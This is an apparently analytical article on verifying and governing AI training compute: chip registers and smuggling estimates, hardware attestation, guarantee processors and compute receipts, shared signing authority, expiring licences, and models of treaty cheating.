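The product is called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on its servers, which sends data on the chips' condition and location to a service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It can't do this for the H100's generation, so its evidence is weakest for many of the chips that smugglers have already moved.

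Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the first version of the software would stop smuggling, because customers could decline to install it. In November 2026, however, Nvidia began requiring the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a similar requirement for all "neoclouds" (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States.

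The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, about twice as many as the split run uses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply. Nvidia can't switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Nvidia's announced purpose is to help BIS, so C's regulator would have to ask Nvidia or the American government for the data. Like a cloud provider, Nvidia profits from the customers it checks.

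### How many chips are already missing

Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how incomplete a new register would be. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but don't explain how they got these figures. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its range was wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because much of the evidence was press reports about individual deals.

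Court cases provide firmer figures for smaller amounts. According to allegations reported by Exame, one intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At roughly $31,000 per H100, a price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips. The real number may well be lower, because servers contain other expensive parts. If the estimate is right, those chips alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

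C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found only $13.4 million worth of three types of Nvidia chips in trade records for smuggling routes through the region between 2022 and 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The prosecutors' case alone is almost 40 times as large, so trade records probably miss most of the traffic.

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in chip purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation there and in the United States. The figure doesn't show how many of the chips, if any, were smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted all its chips there. A register open to independent inspectors would help settle such disputes.

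A register started today would probably miss tens of thousands of chips in China alone, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP within months. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found chip diversion to be fairly small, but that is now hard to defend. The missing chips should matter less over time if new chips are registered at the factory, because older ones wear out and become outdated within a few years.

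### Sovereignty and secrets

Companies worry that a register would show competitors how fast they are expanding. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons for fear of losing trade secrets. To protect such secrets, he proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and only a few randomly chosen racks in each. Counting chips is also much less intrusive than checking what they compute, because inspectors need no access to models, data or code.

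Governments have a more serious worry, which is that rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of their draft is that rivals could watch concentrated chips more easily and, in a crisis, attack them. A government could reasonably refuse to sign for the same reason. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets.

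One such tool would let a state commit to its list without revealing it. The state publishes a digest of each entry, calculated from the entry and a long random number. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing entries, which they could otherwise do because serial numbers follow a pattern. When inspectors choose an entry, the state reveals only that entry and its random number, and an altered entry would no longer match its digest. However, A and B could both list the same chip, and nobody would notice unless inspectors happened to pick both entries.

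Belfield expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent a few powerful states deciding who may own chips, a complaint that cryptography can't resolve. He replies that American export controls already restrict these countries, and that his agreement would at least let them earn access by meeting shared safety standards. This reply is most persuasive to a country that expects the controls to last. After BIS dropped the diffusion rule within four months, countries like these might prefer to wait for better terms.

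## Chips that sign records of their own work

C's regulator could learn from a complete register how many chips the developer of the split run could have used, but not what those chips computed. It would still depend for that on the developer and the two cloud providers, who all earn money from the model. Several research groups want the chips to record their own work instead and sign the records with keys that the chips' owners can't access. The chip would then be the issuer and the provider or developer the holder, and C would mainly have to trust the company that made the chip.

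AI chips already on sale can prove to a distant computer that they are genuine and that they started with approved software. Researchers have so far only proposed ways to count the FLOP used for one model across thousands of chips in a form that a suspicious foreign government could accept.

### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip and records the matching public key. A register uses such a key only to find out which chip is answering. Attestation also covers the software on the machine:

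1. As the chip starts up, it measures each piece of software before running it, which means computing the software's digest.
2. It combines each new digest m with the value R already in a protected part of its memory, and stores the result, H(R, m), in place of R.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the final value of R together with the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's list of public keys. It then compares R with a reference value that the manufacturer has published for approved software.

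Every value depends on the ones before it, so adding, changing or leaving out one piece of software produces a different R. The random number stops an operator from reusing a good report after changing the software.

Sokolov tried these checks on his simulated security chip. A correct, fresh report passed. A report with a different measurement, standing in for a swapped model, failed the comparison with the reference value, and an old report failed because it contained the wrong random number. The simulation shows that the steps work together, but not that a real chip would withstand an owner who wants to cheat. Sokolov also points out that attestation shifts trust rather than removing it, since the verifier has to believe the manufacturer about which keys belong to genuine chips and which software is harmless.

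Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks any system software that lacks an approved signature. The proposals for recording compute generally need both secure boot and attestation, which shows an outsider what software is running. Otherwise, an owner could switch off the record by replacing the recording software.

### What current chips can attest

The main commercial use of attestation is confidential computing, in which a program runs in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six such systems. Those from Intel and AMD protect programs on a computer's central processor but not data in an AI chip's memory. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to that memory, which holds a model's parameters while the chip works on them. The paper cites an industry survey in which 18% of organisations were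 using confidential computing in production in 2025 and another 57% were testing it.

A report from an H100 can therefore show C that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware, the basic software that controls it. (Nvidia's tracking software makes its cryptographic check only on newer chip generations, but the H100 can attest in confidential mode.) The same firmware could support a weather forecast or an illegal training run, so the report alone contains no information about compute.

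A further problem is that Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server as of April 2025, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). With eight chips to a server, the split run would occupy 6,250 servers. Nvidia also didn't claim that its confidential computing would resist sophisticated physical tampering.

| Statement | Position |
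|---|---|
| This chip is genuine and started with approved firmware | On sale |
| This server loaded particular code and data | Early products, and the auditor needs full logs |
| This chip performed a given number of FLOP | Counters exist, but not to resist a dishonest owner |
| All the chips together spent a given number of FLOP on this model | Proposal |
| The data centre did no other large training run | Proposal |

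The second row describes work by two start-ups, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software a machine starts with, and a temporary key signs the code and data it loads afterwards. An auditor with the detailed logs can compare them with the signatures. This could show C which data went into a model, but the developer would have to give the auditor access to its records.

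The H100 already contains the counters in the third row. Ansari reports that they track FLOP, memory use and power, but engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. He considers them good enough for domestic rules when providers cooperate, but the weakest option against a hostile owner. He classes metering that governments could rely on as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

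### Certificates for each job

Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot to make every chip in a data centre run system software that documents the chip's work. The software would produce a workload certificate, a signed statement of, for example, which code and data produced a certain model.

The operator first declares whether a job will train a model or run a finished one, and where in memory the model's parameters and data will be. The system software checks this declaration against the job as it runs. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their changes to the parameters, so those exchanges should involve the memory declared to hold the parameters. The software can then run any tests the rules require, such as a safety evaluation, or sign a log that the verifier tests later in a protected environment. This lets C learn the result without seeing the model, and lets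 the developer have the model tested without seeing the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The software has to look inside the job because an operator could hide the model it really trained in an output that looks harmless. Recognising deliberately disguised parameters and data is still unsolved, and is probably the hardest problem in this design.

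An operator could also withhold an inconvenient certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of its certificates in storage where the number can only go up. If the count is 212 and the operator hands over 211, the verifier knows one is missing. Alternatively, the chip could lose some of its functions until the verifier confirms receipt of the latest certificates.

An operator could also connect ordinary chips to the ones that keep records, and the ordinary chips could do part of the training unrecorded. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that another chip runs the same recording software before exchanging data with it, and the certificate could list every chip that took part.

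### A second processor to watch the first

Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips will soon be secure enough to sign reliable records of their own work, because manufacturers prioritise speed and quick release, which compete with security. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using a separate device, the guarantee processor. It would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything passing between the chip and the rest of the data centre. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private key and could no longer sign anything. Its design would be public so that rival states could check it for hidden functions.

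A small processor that does one thing is easier to inspect than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. Petrie and Aarne expect new firmware or software for existing chips to be the fastest option, but it would rely on the limited security those chips already have. They consider the network card the most promising of the parts that outsiders could modify, because it already carries the traffic between servers and a data centre can replace it without touching the AI chips. The enclosure may be harder to get right, since it has to keep intruders out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip.

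The guarantee processor has to count the operations on the chip next to it. It could read the chip's counters, examine the instructions the chip receives, or estimate the count from the chip's power use. Petrie and Aarne assume that one of these will work well enough, so the rest of their method depends on a measurement that nobody has yet shown to be reliable against someone trying to cheat. The processor could also check the chip's work by repeating a random sample of calculations and comparing the answers. To match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

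### Adding receipts without counting twice

Each guarantee processor issues a compute receipt, a signed record of what its chip computed, and attaches it to the chip's results. A simple running total would count some work twice, because chips in a training run constantly send results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. The second chip's total is 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

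Their solution is a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed.

| Event | First chip's log | Second chip's log |
|---|---|---|
| First chip computes | First: 2,000 | Empty |
| Second chip receives the result and computes | First: 2,000 | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 |
| First chip receives the new result | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 | First: 2,000; second: 1,000 |

When a log arrives, the receiving device compares it with its own, entry by entry. For each chip s it keeps the larger figure,

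L(s) = max(L_own(s), L_received(s)),

and the total is the sum of L(s) over all chips. The first chip's 2,000 FLOP come back to it in the second chip's log, but they match an entry it already has and change nothing.

In the split run, the 30,000 logs from A contribute 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and the 20,000 from B contribute 0.6 × 10^26, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26. The separate entries also prevent double counting. The two sites exchange model updates throughout the run, so by the end each site's log includes nearly all of the other's work. If the two receipts showed only totals, each would show about 1.5 × 10^26, and a regulator who added them would get about twice the true figure. With the full logs, a guarantee processor can detect that the entries belong to the same 50,000 chips.

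The developer may not want competitors to learn exactly how much compute it used. Petrie and colleagues would therefore let a guarantee processor read the detailed receipts and sign a less detailed one, such as "below 2 × 10^26 FLOP". C could check the signature without seeing the figures for either site.

That statement would be of little use to C if C's threshold were 10^26, because the model could be on either side of it. C would have to ask for a receipt showing whether the total was above 10^26. The method also makes revocation harder. If somebody later steals the keys of some chips in B, C can't tell from the short receipt whether those chips contributed. The developer would have to keep the full logs and have a guarantee processor recalculate the total without those chips.

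Receipts follow the model from one machine to the next, so they cover work that a cloud provider's records miss. They would also help when one company trains a model in A and another trains it further in B. The second company would receive the first's signed count with the model and could calculate whether its own work exceeds the EU's one-third limit.

The logs leave out some work. If a chip generates practice answers for the model and discards the bad ones, the computation behind the discarded answers doesn't affect any data that leaves the chip and may never enter another chip's log. A regulator that wants to count that computation would need a different rule.

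### Ten thousand chips without receipts

Receipts show what a developer did. Showing that it did nothing more requires compute accounting for the whole data centre. Suppose the provider in A owns 40,000 chips, and its receipts cover the 30,000 in the split run. The other 10,000 could have performed

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.5 × 10^6 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

in the same 87 days.

| | Chips | FLOP in 87 days |
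|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the site in A, at the split run's useful speed | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Covered by receipts | 30,000 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 10,000 | 0.3 × 10^26 |

The chips may have been idle or running another customer's chatbot. If they have guarantee processors, the provider can prove which. If they don't, C should assume the worst case, that they all worked on the same model and raised its total to 1.8 × 10^26. Counting only this site, the receipt for "below 2 × 10^26" would still be true, but one for "below 1.6 × 10^26" might not be. The unexplained capacity is also three times the EU's threshold, so the provider could have used it to train a separate model that the developer should have reported to the Commission.

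Capacity is harder to define than it appears in the table, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting. The ceiling for the 30,000 chips covered by receipts is 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP, not 0.9 × 10^26. A guarantee processor that records everything on its chip would detect a second job run during the waiting time. Inspectors who rely on outside measurements, such as power meters, would have to estimate how fast a well-run training job should be and look for jobs that are suspiciously slow. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the open research problems.

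They also warn that a developer could stay just below the limit in several places at once, for example with some unexplained chips in A and others at a hidden site. They suggest setting the limit for each check at perhaps half the amount that matters overall. Receipts can't reveal the hidden site, so compute accounting still depends on a nearly complete count of the world's chips.

### Compute disguised as data

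A developer could also hide earlier work by loading its results into a new run as ordinary training data. Suppose the developer finishes the part in A, erases the logs, and loads the half-trained model in B as if it were a collection of texts. The chips in B would start counting from zero and end at 0.6 × 10^26. A milder form of this problem arises when a developer trains a model on text that another large model wrote.

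Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor record the digest and size of everything that enters from outside. An auditor could then inspect samples of the data and sign the matching digest if people, not another model, had produced the data. The auditor would learn a good deal about the developer's data, which is often closely guarded.

Their other solution is to require a delay before developers can use new data. The developer would have to show that the digest existed some months earlier, for example by having published it then. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. This wouldn't stop a patient developer, and it would annoy honest ones who want to train on recent news. They would allow small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as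 the log records the running total.

### What the records would cost

The estimates come from the designers and are rough, but they show which kinds of record are practical.

| Task | Estimated burden |
|---|---|
| FLOP log with entries for a million chips | About 30 megabytes |
| Log of every instruction package, 100,000 chips | 1 gigabyte per second |
| Encrypting traffic to the wider network | About 0.5% of an H100's computing power |
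| Encrypting the direct links between chips | About 3% |
| Encrypting traffic between a chip and its memory | About 11% |

The FLOP log for the 50,000 chips of the split run would take up only about 1.4 megabytes, at 28 bytes per chip. A detailed log of every package of instructions would grow by 0.5 gigabytes per second and reach 3.75 million gigabytes by the end of the run, so devices would have to analyse it piece by piece during the run. Storing all the traffic between chips would be even less practical. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single monitoring point could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so they would keep random samples instead.

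The FLOP log is small, but each device sends a copy with every result it passes on. Petrie and Aarne conclude that this hardly matters next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. It would matter more for short, frequent messages, although they suggest that devices along the way could summarise the logs of whole groups of chips. Ansari considers it an open question how much routing everything through a guarantee processor would reduce performance, and the encryption figures are only a partial answer.

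Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that companies would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. They expect an outside project with $10 million to $100 million to take two to four years if the device fits easily into existing data centres. Building the device into new AI chips and waiting for those chips to replace the old ones in leading projects would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

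### Whose table of keys?

C can check a receipt only if it knows which public keys belong to genuine chips. Today the manufacturer normally supplies that information in a table. Nvidia already lets customers check attestations against such a table on machines with no internet connection, so C wouldn't have to ask Nvidia's permission for each check. But C would still have to trust the table, which for most of the chips in leading data centres comes from one company in one country.

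A manufacturer could add a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign any receipt it liked. Its government could order it to do this, or to remove a rival's chips from the table. A dishonest chip maker could forge compute records for every country that uses its chips, whereas a state in the passport system can forge only its own passports.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each party that monitors the manufacture of the guarantee processors publish its own table of the processors' keys, so that anyone could compare the tables. If the manufacturer's table contained a million keys and the tables from the American, Chinese and European observers all contained the same 999,000, the other thousand would need an explanation. The proposal is one of the more practical ideas in this field because it is cheap and needs no central authority.

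The comparison is useful only if the observers record the keys themselves at the factory, because three copies of the manufacturer's file would always match. The method can't detect whether someone copied a private key before the chip left the building, since the public key would be the same in every table. It also doesn't help with the millions of chips that companies installed before any observer was present.

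### When the verifier distrusts the maker

The United States would hardly accept a receipt because Huawei had vouched for the chip, and China would feel the same about Nvidia. Baker and colleagues describe what a verifier could do about a chip designer it doesn't trust:

- It could replace the designer's authority to sign new firmware with an authority that both sides accept.
- The two sides could calculate the reference values together, by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment.
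- Inspectors could take chips at random, remove their layers one at a time under an electron microscope, and compare the circuits with the published design.

The last of these destroys the chip and is slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could speed it up by examining many copies at once, each at a different layer, or by looking only at the part that handles security. They would also have to check the published design, because the design itself could contain a back door. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs, so that one dishonest supplier couldn't falsify a record.

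Researchers have defeated the attestation systems of some leading chip makers. Manufacturers can repair some faults with new firmware, but usually not faults in the circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for putting the record-keeping in a separate device, which would be much cheaper to replace than the AI chip.

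Ansari thinks governments should ask for hardware that reveals tampering instead of hardware that nobody can break. This is the more realistic aim for compute records. A provider might alter a few chips unnoticed, but hiding a large training run would mean breaking thousands of seals before the next inspection. Revealing tampering would not be enough for chips meant to block forbidden work, because the owner may have finished the work by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

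### Repeating part of a training run

C could also ask for a proof of training, which doesn't require trusted chips in the developer's data centre. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints. The developer would hand over its checkpoints, code and data in a protected setting. The verifier would pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them on its own trusted machines, and check that the result roughly matches the later checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because chips working in parallel round numbers in slightly different ways.

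Suppose the split run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and 10% of them are false. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false interval. Repeating those 30 intervals would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 130 days on 1,000 chips at the split run's speed. If the developer saved checkpoints ten times as often, repeating 30 intervals would take 13 days.

Sampling is poor at catching fraud concentrated in one place. A developer could join records from two different runs, so that only the interval where they meet is false, and a sample of 30 would find it about 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues would add quick tests for every interval, such as checks for sudden jumps in the model's parameters. They would also make the developer use a random starting point and data order that it can't choose, which makes it much harder to invent a plausible history afterwards.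 Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. The random order doesn't suit methods in which the model produces its own training data as it learns, and the developer's code could contain tricks that insert a result prepared in advance.

Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods he reviewed. It also doesn't replace compute accounting, because a developer could give C a valid proof for the 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the split run and still use the 10,000 spare chips in A for something else.

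## Signing authority shared among governments

The guarantee processor is a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and record its work. Its software would need updates as engineers find faults and governments change their rules. Because whoever can sign those updates controls the chip, several researchers propose that governments share the authority, so that a chip accepts an update only when enough governments have signed it.

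Nobody has deployed such a system. Ansari ranks hardware that enforces rules among the least mature mechanisms he reviewed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough. The US–China draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves its members to develop tamper-resistant controls.

### How a chip counts signatures

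Under k-of-n approval, an action is valid only when at least k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for software updates. The guarantee processor stores the number k and the public keys of the n authorised signers. When an owner loads an update with its signatures, the processor does the following:

1. It computes the update's digest.
2. It takes the next signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list.
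3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer.
4. It checks the signature against the digest with the signer's public key and, if they match, adds one to the count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose countries A, B and C from the split run share authority with two others, D and E, and three of the five must sign. An update arrives with two signatures from A, one from B, one from a country outside the five, and one that C made for an earlier draft. The processor counts A only once and ignores the outside country's signature. C's signature fails because the earlier draft has a different digest. That leaves two valid signatures, so the processor rejects the update until another of the five, such as D, signs the final version.

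The processor can verify an update without an internet connection or a central office. A thief with only one country's key can't get an update accepted, whereas a browser accepts a certificate from any one of the authorities it trusts.

Some updates could need more signatures than others. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number, such as a compute limit, within a set range. Changing the list of signers should need the most signatures, since otherwise three of the five countries could remove the other two and govern alone.

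It is easy to prove that a country signed an update, because anyone can check the signature. Proving that it did not sign one is much harder and would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

### Vetoes and votes

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines who should hold the signing keys. In its basic design, a small group of "approvers", which are major states or blocs, must all sign every change to the rules. Each approver can then veto a rule aimed against it. The drawback is that the approver least worried about risk decides how strict the rules are, and each additional approver slows agreement.

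The main alternative is a vote, in which an update needs k of n votes and some states hold more votes than others. If a state can't block an update by itself, the others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that state, perhaps to make it share its technology.

Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block an update, but this is one too few. If a state holds b votes, the others hold n − b and can pass the update without it whenever n − b is at least k. To block it, the state needs

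b ≥ n − k + 1.

If a signature requires seven of ten votes, a state with three votes cannot block it, because the other states still have the seven they need. A state with four votes can block it, since the others have only six.

A state can also have votes that never matter. Suppose the United States and China hold four votes each, all smaller states together hold two, and seven are required. The two large states have eight votes together and can pass anything they agree on. If they disagree, each reaches only six votes even with all the smaller states' support, so the smaller states can't change any result despite holding a fifth of the votes.

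Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. But they see a case for letting a large majority overrule a single state, since that could stop one state from becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if none of them knew which of them would be overruled.

### Rules that expire

An owner who dislikes a new rule could decline to install the update that contains it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each update a limited lifetime, for example three months, or one month for early versions that are likely to contain bugs. A clock in the device tracks this lifetime, and the chip locks if the owner hasn't installed a newer version by the time it ends.

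If all five countries must sign each update and they can't agree on the next one, every chip under the agreement could stop working. One country could refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. It would have even more leverage if it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal could then disable the other countries' chips while its own kept running.

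Aarne and Petrie propose to solve this by making the existing rules easier to extend than to change. For example, all five countries might have to sign a new rule, but only three would have to sign to extend the old one. This works less well in a small group. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can still block the extension and make demands of the third.

Approvers can abuse extensions that are too easy to sign. Suppose all five countries sign a stricter rule after a dangerous discovery, but a single signature is enough to extend the old one. One country could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rule in its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder. Chips could report their software version to inspectors, although a country could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each country could also keep its signing key inside a guarantee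 processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this last option to further research.

They also mention that some people might welcome deadlock, on the grounds that research with consequences for the whole world should continue only with every major state's consent. That argument is harder to accept because a deadlock would also shut down AI systems that people already depend on.

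A baseline ruleset is meant to make this possible. It is a set of permissions that remain when the current rules expire, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, as well as particular jobs the authorities have signed as safe. If the rules expired on day 60 of the split run, training would stop at both sites, but a hospital could keep using an approved model.

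Owners can rely on the baseline only if governments can't revoke it, but then governments also can't force owners to install a corrected version, so an approved model would stay approved even if it turned out to be dangerous. Deciding how much the baseline should allow is also hard, since a generous one would weaken every later rule and a very strict one would protect nobody. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

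### Why permission should run out

Governments may also want to control particular chips or training runs. They could do this with an operating licence, which is a signed permission to use a chip, or to do a particular kind of work on it, for a limited time. The authority withdraws the permission by refusing to renew it.

A licensed chip stops working unless its license is renewed, so its owner gains nothing by blocking messages. Sending the chip a signal to stop would be simpler, but a smuggler could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet or putting it in a shielded room, and the chip would keep working.

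Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit he calls a security block, which lets a chip work only while it has a licensed usage allowance. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the signing authority. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block switches off a part of the chip that the rest can't work without. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

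Petrie would put thousands of these blocks in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion. No one has built the design yet, and it can't be added to existing chips.

Licences avoid much of the usual difficulty with revocation, because a chip stops when its licence expires, even if it receives no revocation notice. After a decision to revoke, the chip can run for at most the time left on its last licence. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for operators, especially at secure sites with no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such sites receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

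Licences could also make chips useless after a government reports them lost. If nobody renews the chips' licences, whoever has the chips can't use them, including a government that lied about the loss. This only works if that government can't sign the renewal by itself.

### One signature or all of them

Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, chips stop only when every government refuses to sign, which protects owners against a hostile government. If all must sign, any one government can stop everyone's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie think this could help states that are behind in AI, which could threaten a veto to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

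The choice also affects how often the group makes mistakes. Suppose each of the five countries has a 5% chance of signing a licence that it should refuse, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least k of them make this mistake is

P(k) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5−i), for i from k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i countries out of five. Suppose each country also has a 5% chance of refusing a licence that it should sign. The group wrongly refuses a licence when too few countries are left to reach k.

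| Signatures needed | Licence wrongly issued | Licence wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If developers made 1,000 dangerous applications, the group would approve about 226 of them under the any-one rule and about one under three-of-five. If all five members had to approve, the group would approve one in 3.2 million dangerous applications, but it would also refuse more than a fifth of safe applications.

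The chance of a wrongful refusal grows when a project needs several licences. The split run lasts 87 days, so the developer needs three 30-day licences. If the countries decide afresh each time and all five must sign, a safe run has a 54% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. If only three of the five must sign, the chance is about 0.35%.

A licence would also help with the split, because the developer could apply once for the whole run, and the guarantee processors in A and B could use the combined compute receipts to stop training at the approved total. C could check the signatures on the licence without asking A or B for their records. It would still have to trust the receipts, and trust that the other governments had examined the application carefully.

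### Countries that decide together

Allied governments often share intelligence and follow one another's judgement, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The next table shows how often the group would wrongly issue a licence if the members of a bloc always decided the same way, and each bloc and each country outside a bloc had a 5% chance of error.

| Signatures needed | Five independent countries | One bloc of three, two others | Two blocs of two, one other |
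|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 5% | 0.73% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |

With a bloc of three, the three-of-five rule is no safer than a single country, because the bloc always decides the outcome. The rule's error rate is 43 times as high as with five independent countries. Requiring all five to sign is still much safer, although wrongful issue is 400 times as likely as it would be if the countries were independent. For wrongful refusals, the any-one and all-five figures again swap, and the three-of-five figures stay the same.

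The number of signatures required, k, is therefore a poor guide to a rule's safety. If two rival blocs have two countries each and a fifth country is neutral, neither bloc can issue a licence alone. Countries designing such a system should make k larger than the biggest bloc and ensure that the countries outside that bloc can't be outvoted on every question.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong decision is an honest mistake. Under the any-one rule, a developer can apply to the least strict government, and if that government signs everything, the other four make no difference. The three-of-five rule is more robust. If two countries signed every application, the group would approve a dangerous one only if at least one of the other three made a mistake, which has a 14.3% chance. If all five must sign, one government that wants to harm a rival can block every application from the rival's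 companies.

### Checking compliance or enforcing it

States could share signing authority and still disagree about whether the chips should enforce the rules. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence that a state is following the rules, and other states retaliate if it isn't. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

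Aarne and Petrie think verification may be more stable than enforced rules, even though a government can't abandon enforced rules overnight. If one side catches the other cheating under a verification-based agreement, it can respond immediately because nothing blocks its own chips. Under enforced rules, a state that found a way around the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

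They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth w. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If q is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins an otherwise survivable race, cheating does not pay as long as

w × (1 − q) × p < 1.

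Aarne and Petrie take w = 1.5 and q = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p, the cheater's chance of winning, is above 74%. If verification exposes cheating so quickly that p is 0.55, cheating is worth about 0.74 and the agreement holds. If a flaw in enforced rules raises p to 0.85, cheating is worth about 1.15 and the agreement fails.

The result depends heavily on the values chosen.

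| Value of winning, w | Risk of catastrophe, q | Cheating pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Aarne and Petrie concede that w could be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. At w = 4, neither kind of agreement would hold unless states thought a race was very dangerous. In the model, a side never gains by cheating if q is above 1 − 1/w, even if it is certain to win the race. For w = 1.5, this limit is 33%. Aarne and Petrie print the limit as 1/w, which doesn't follow from their condition.

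Another weak assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would probably prefer defeat to extinction, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating becomes worthwhile at a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%.

The comparison between the two kinds of agreement depends almost entirely on p, which nobody has measured. Verification keeps p low only if it exposes cheating quickly, and it can't expose cheating on chips missing from the register. For enforced rules, p is high mainly if one software flaw unlocks many chips at once. If a state had to open and modify its chips one at a time, its rival might have months to notice. Enforced rules would also be better if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

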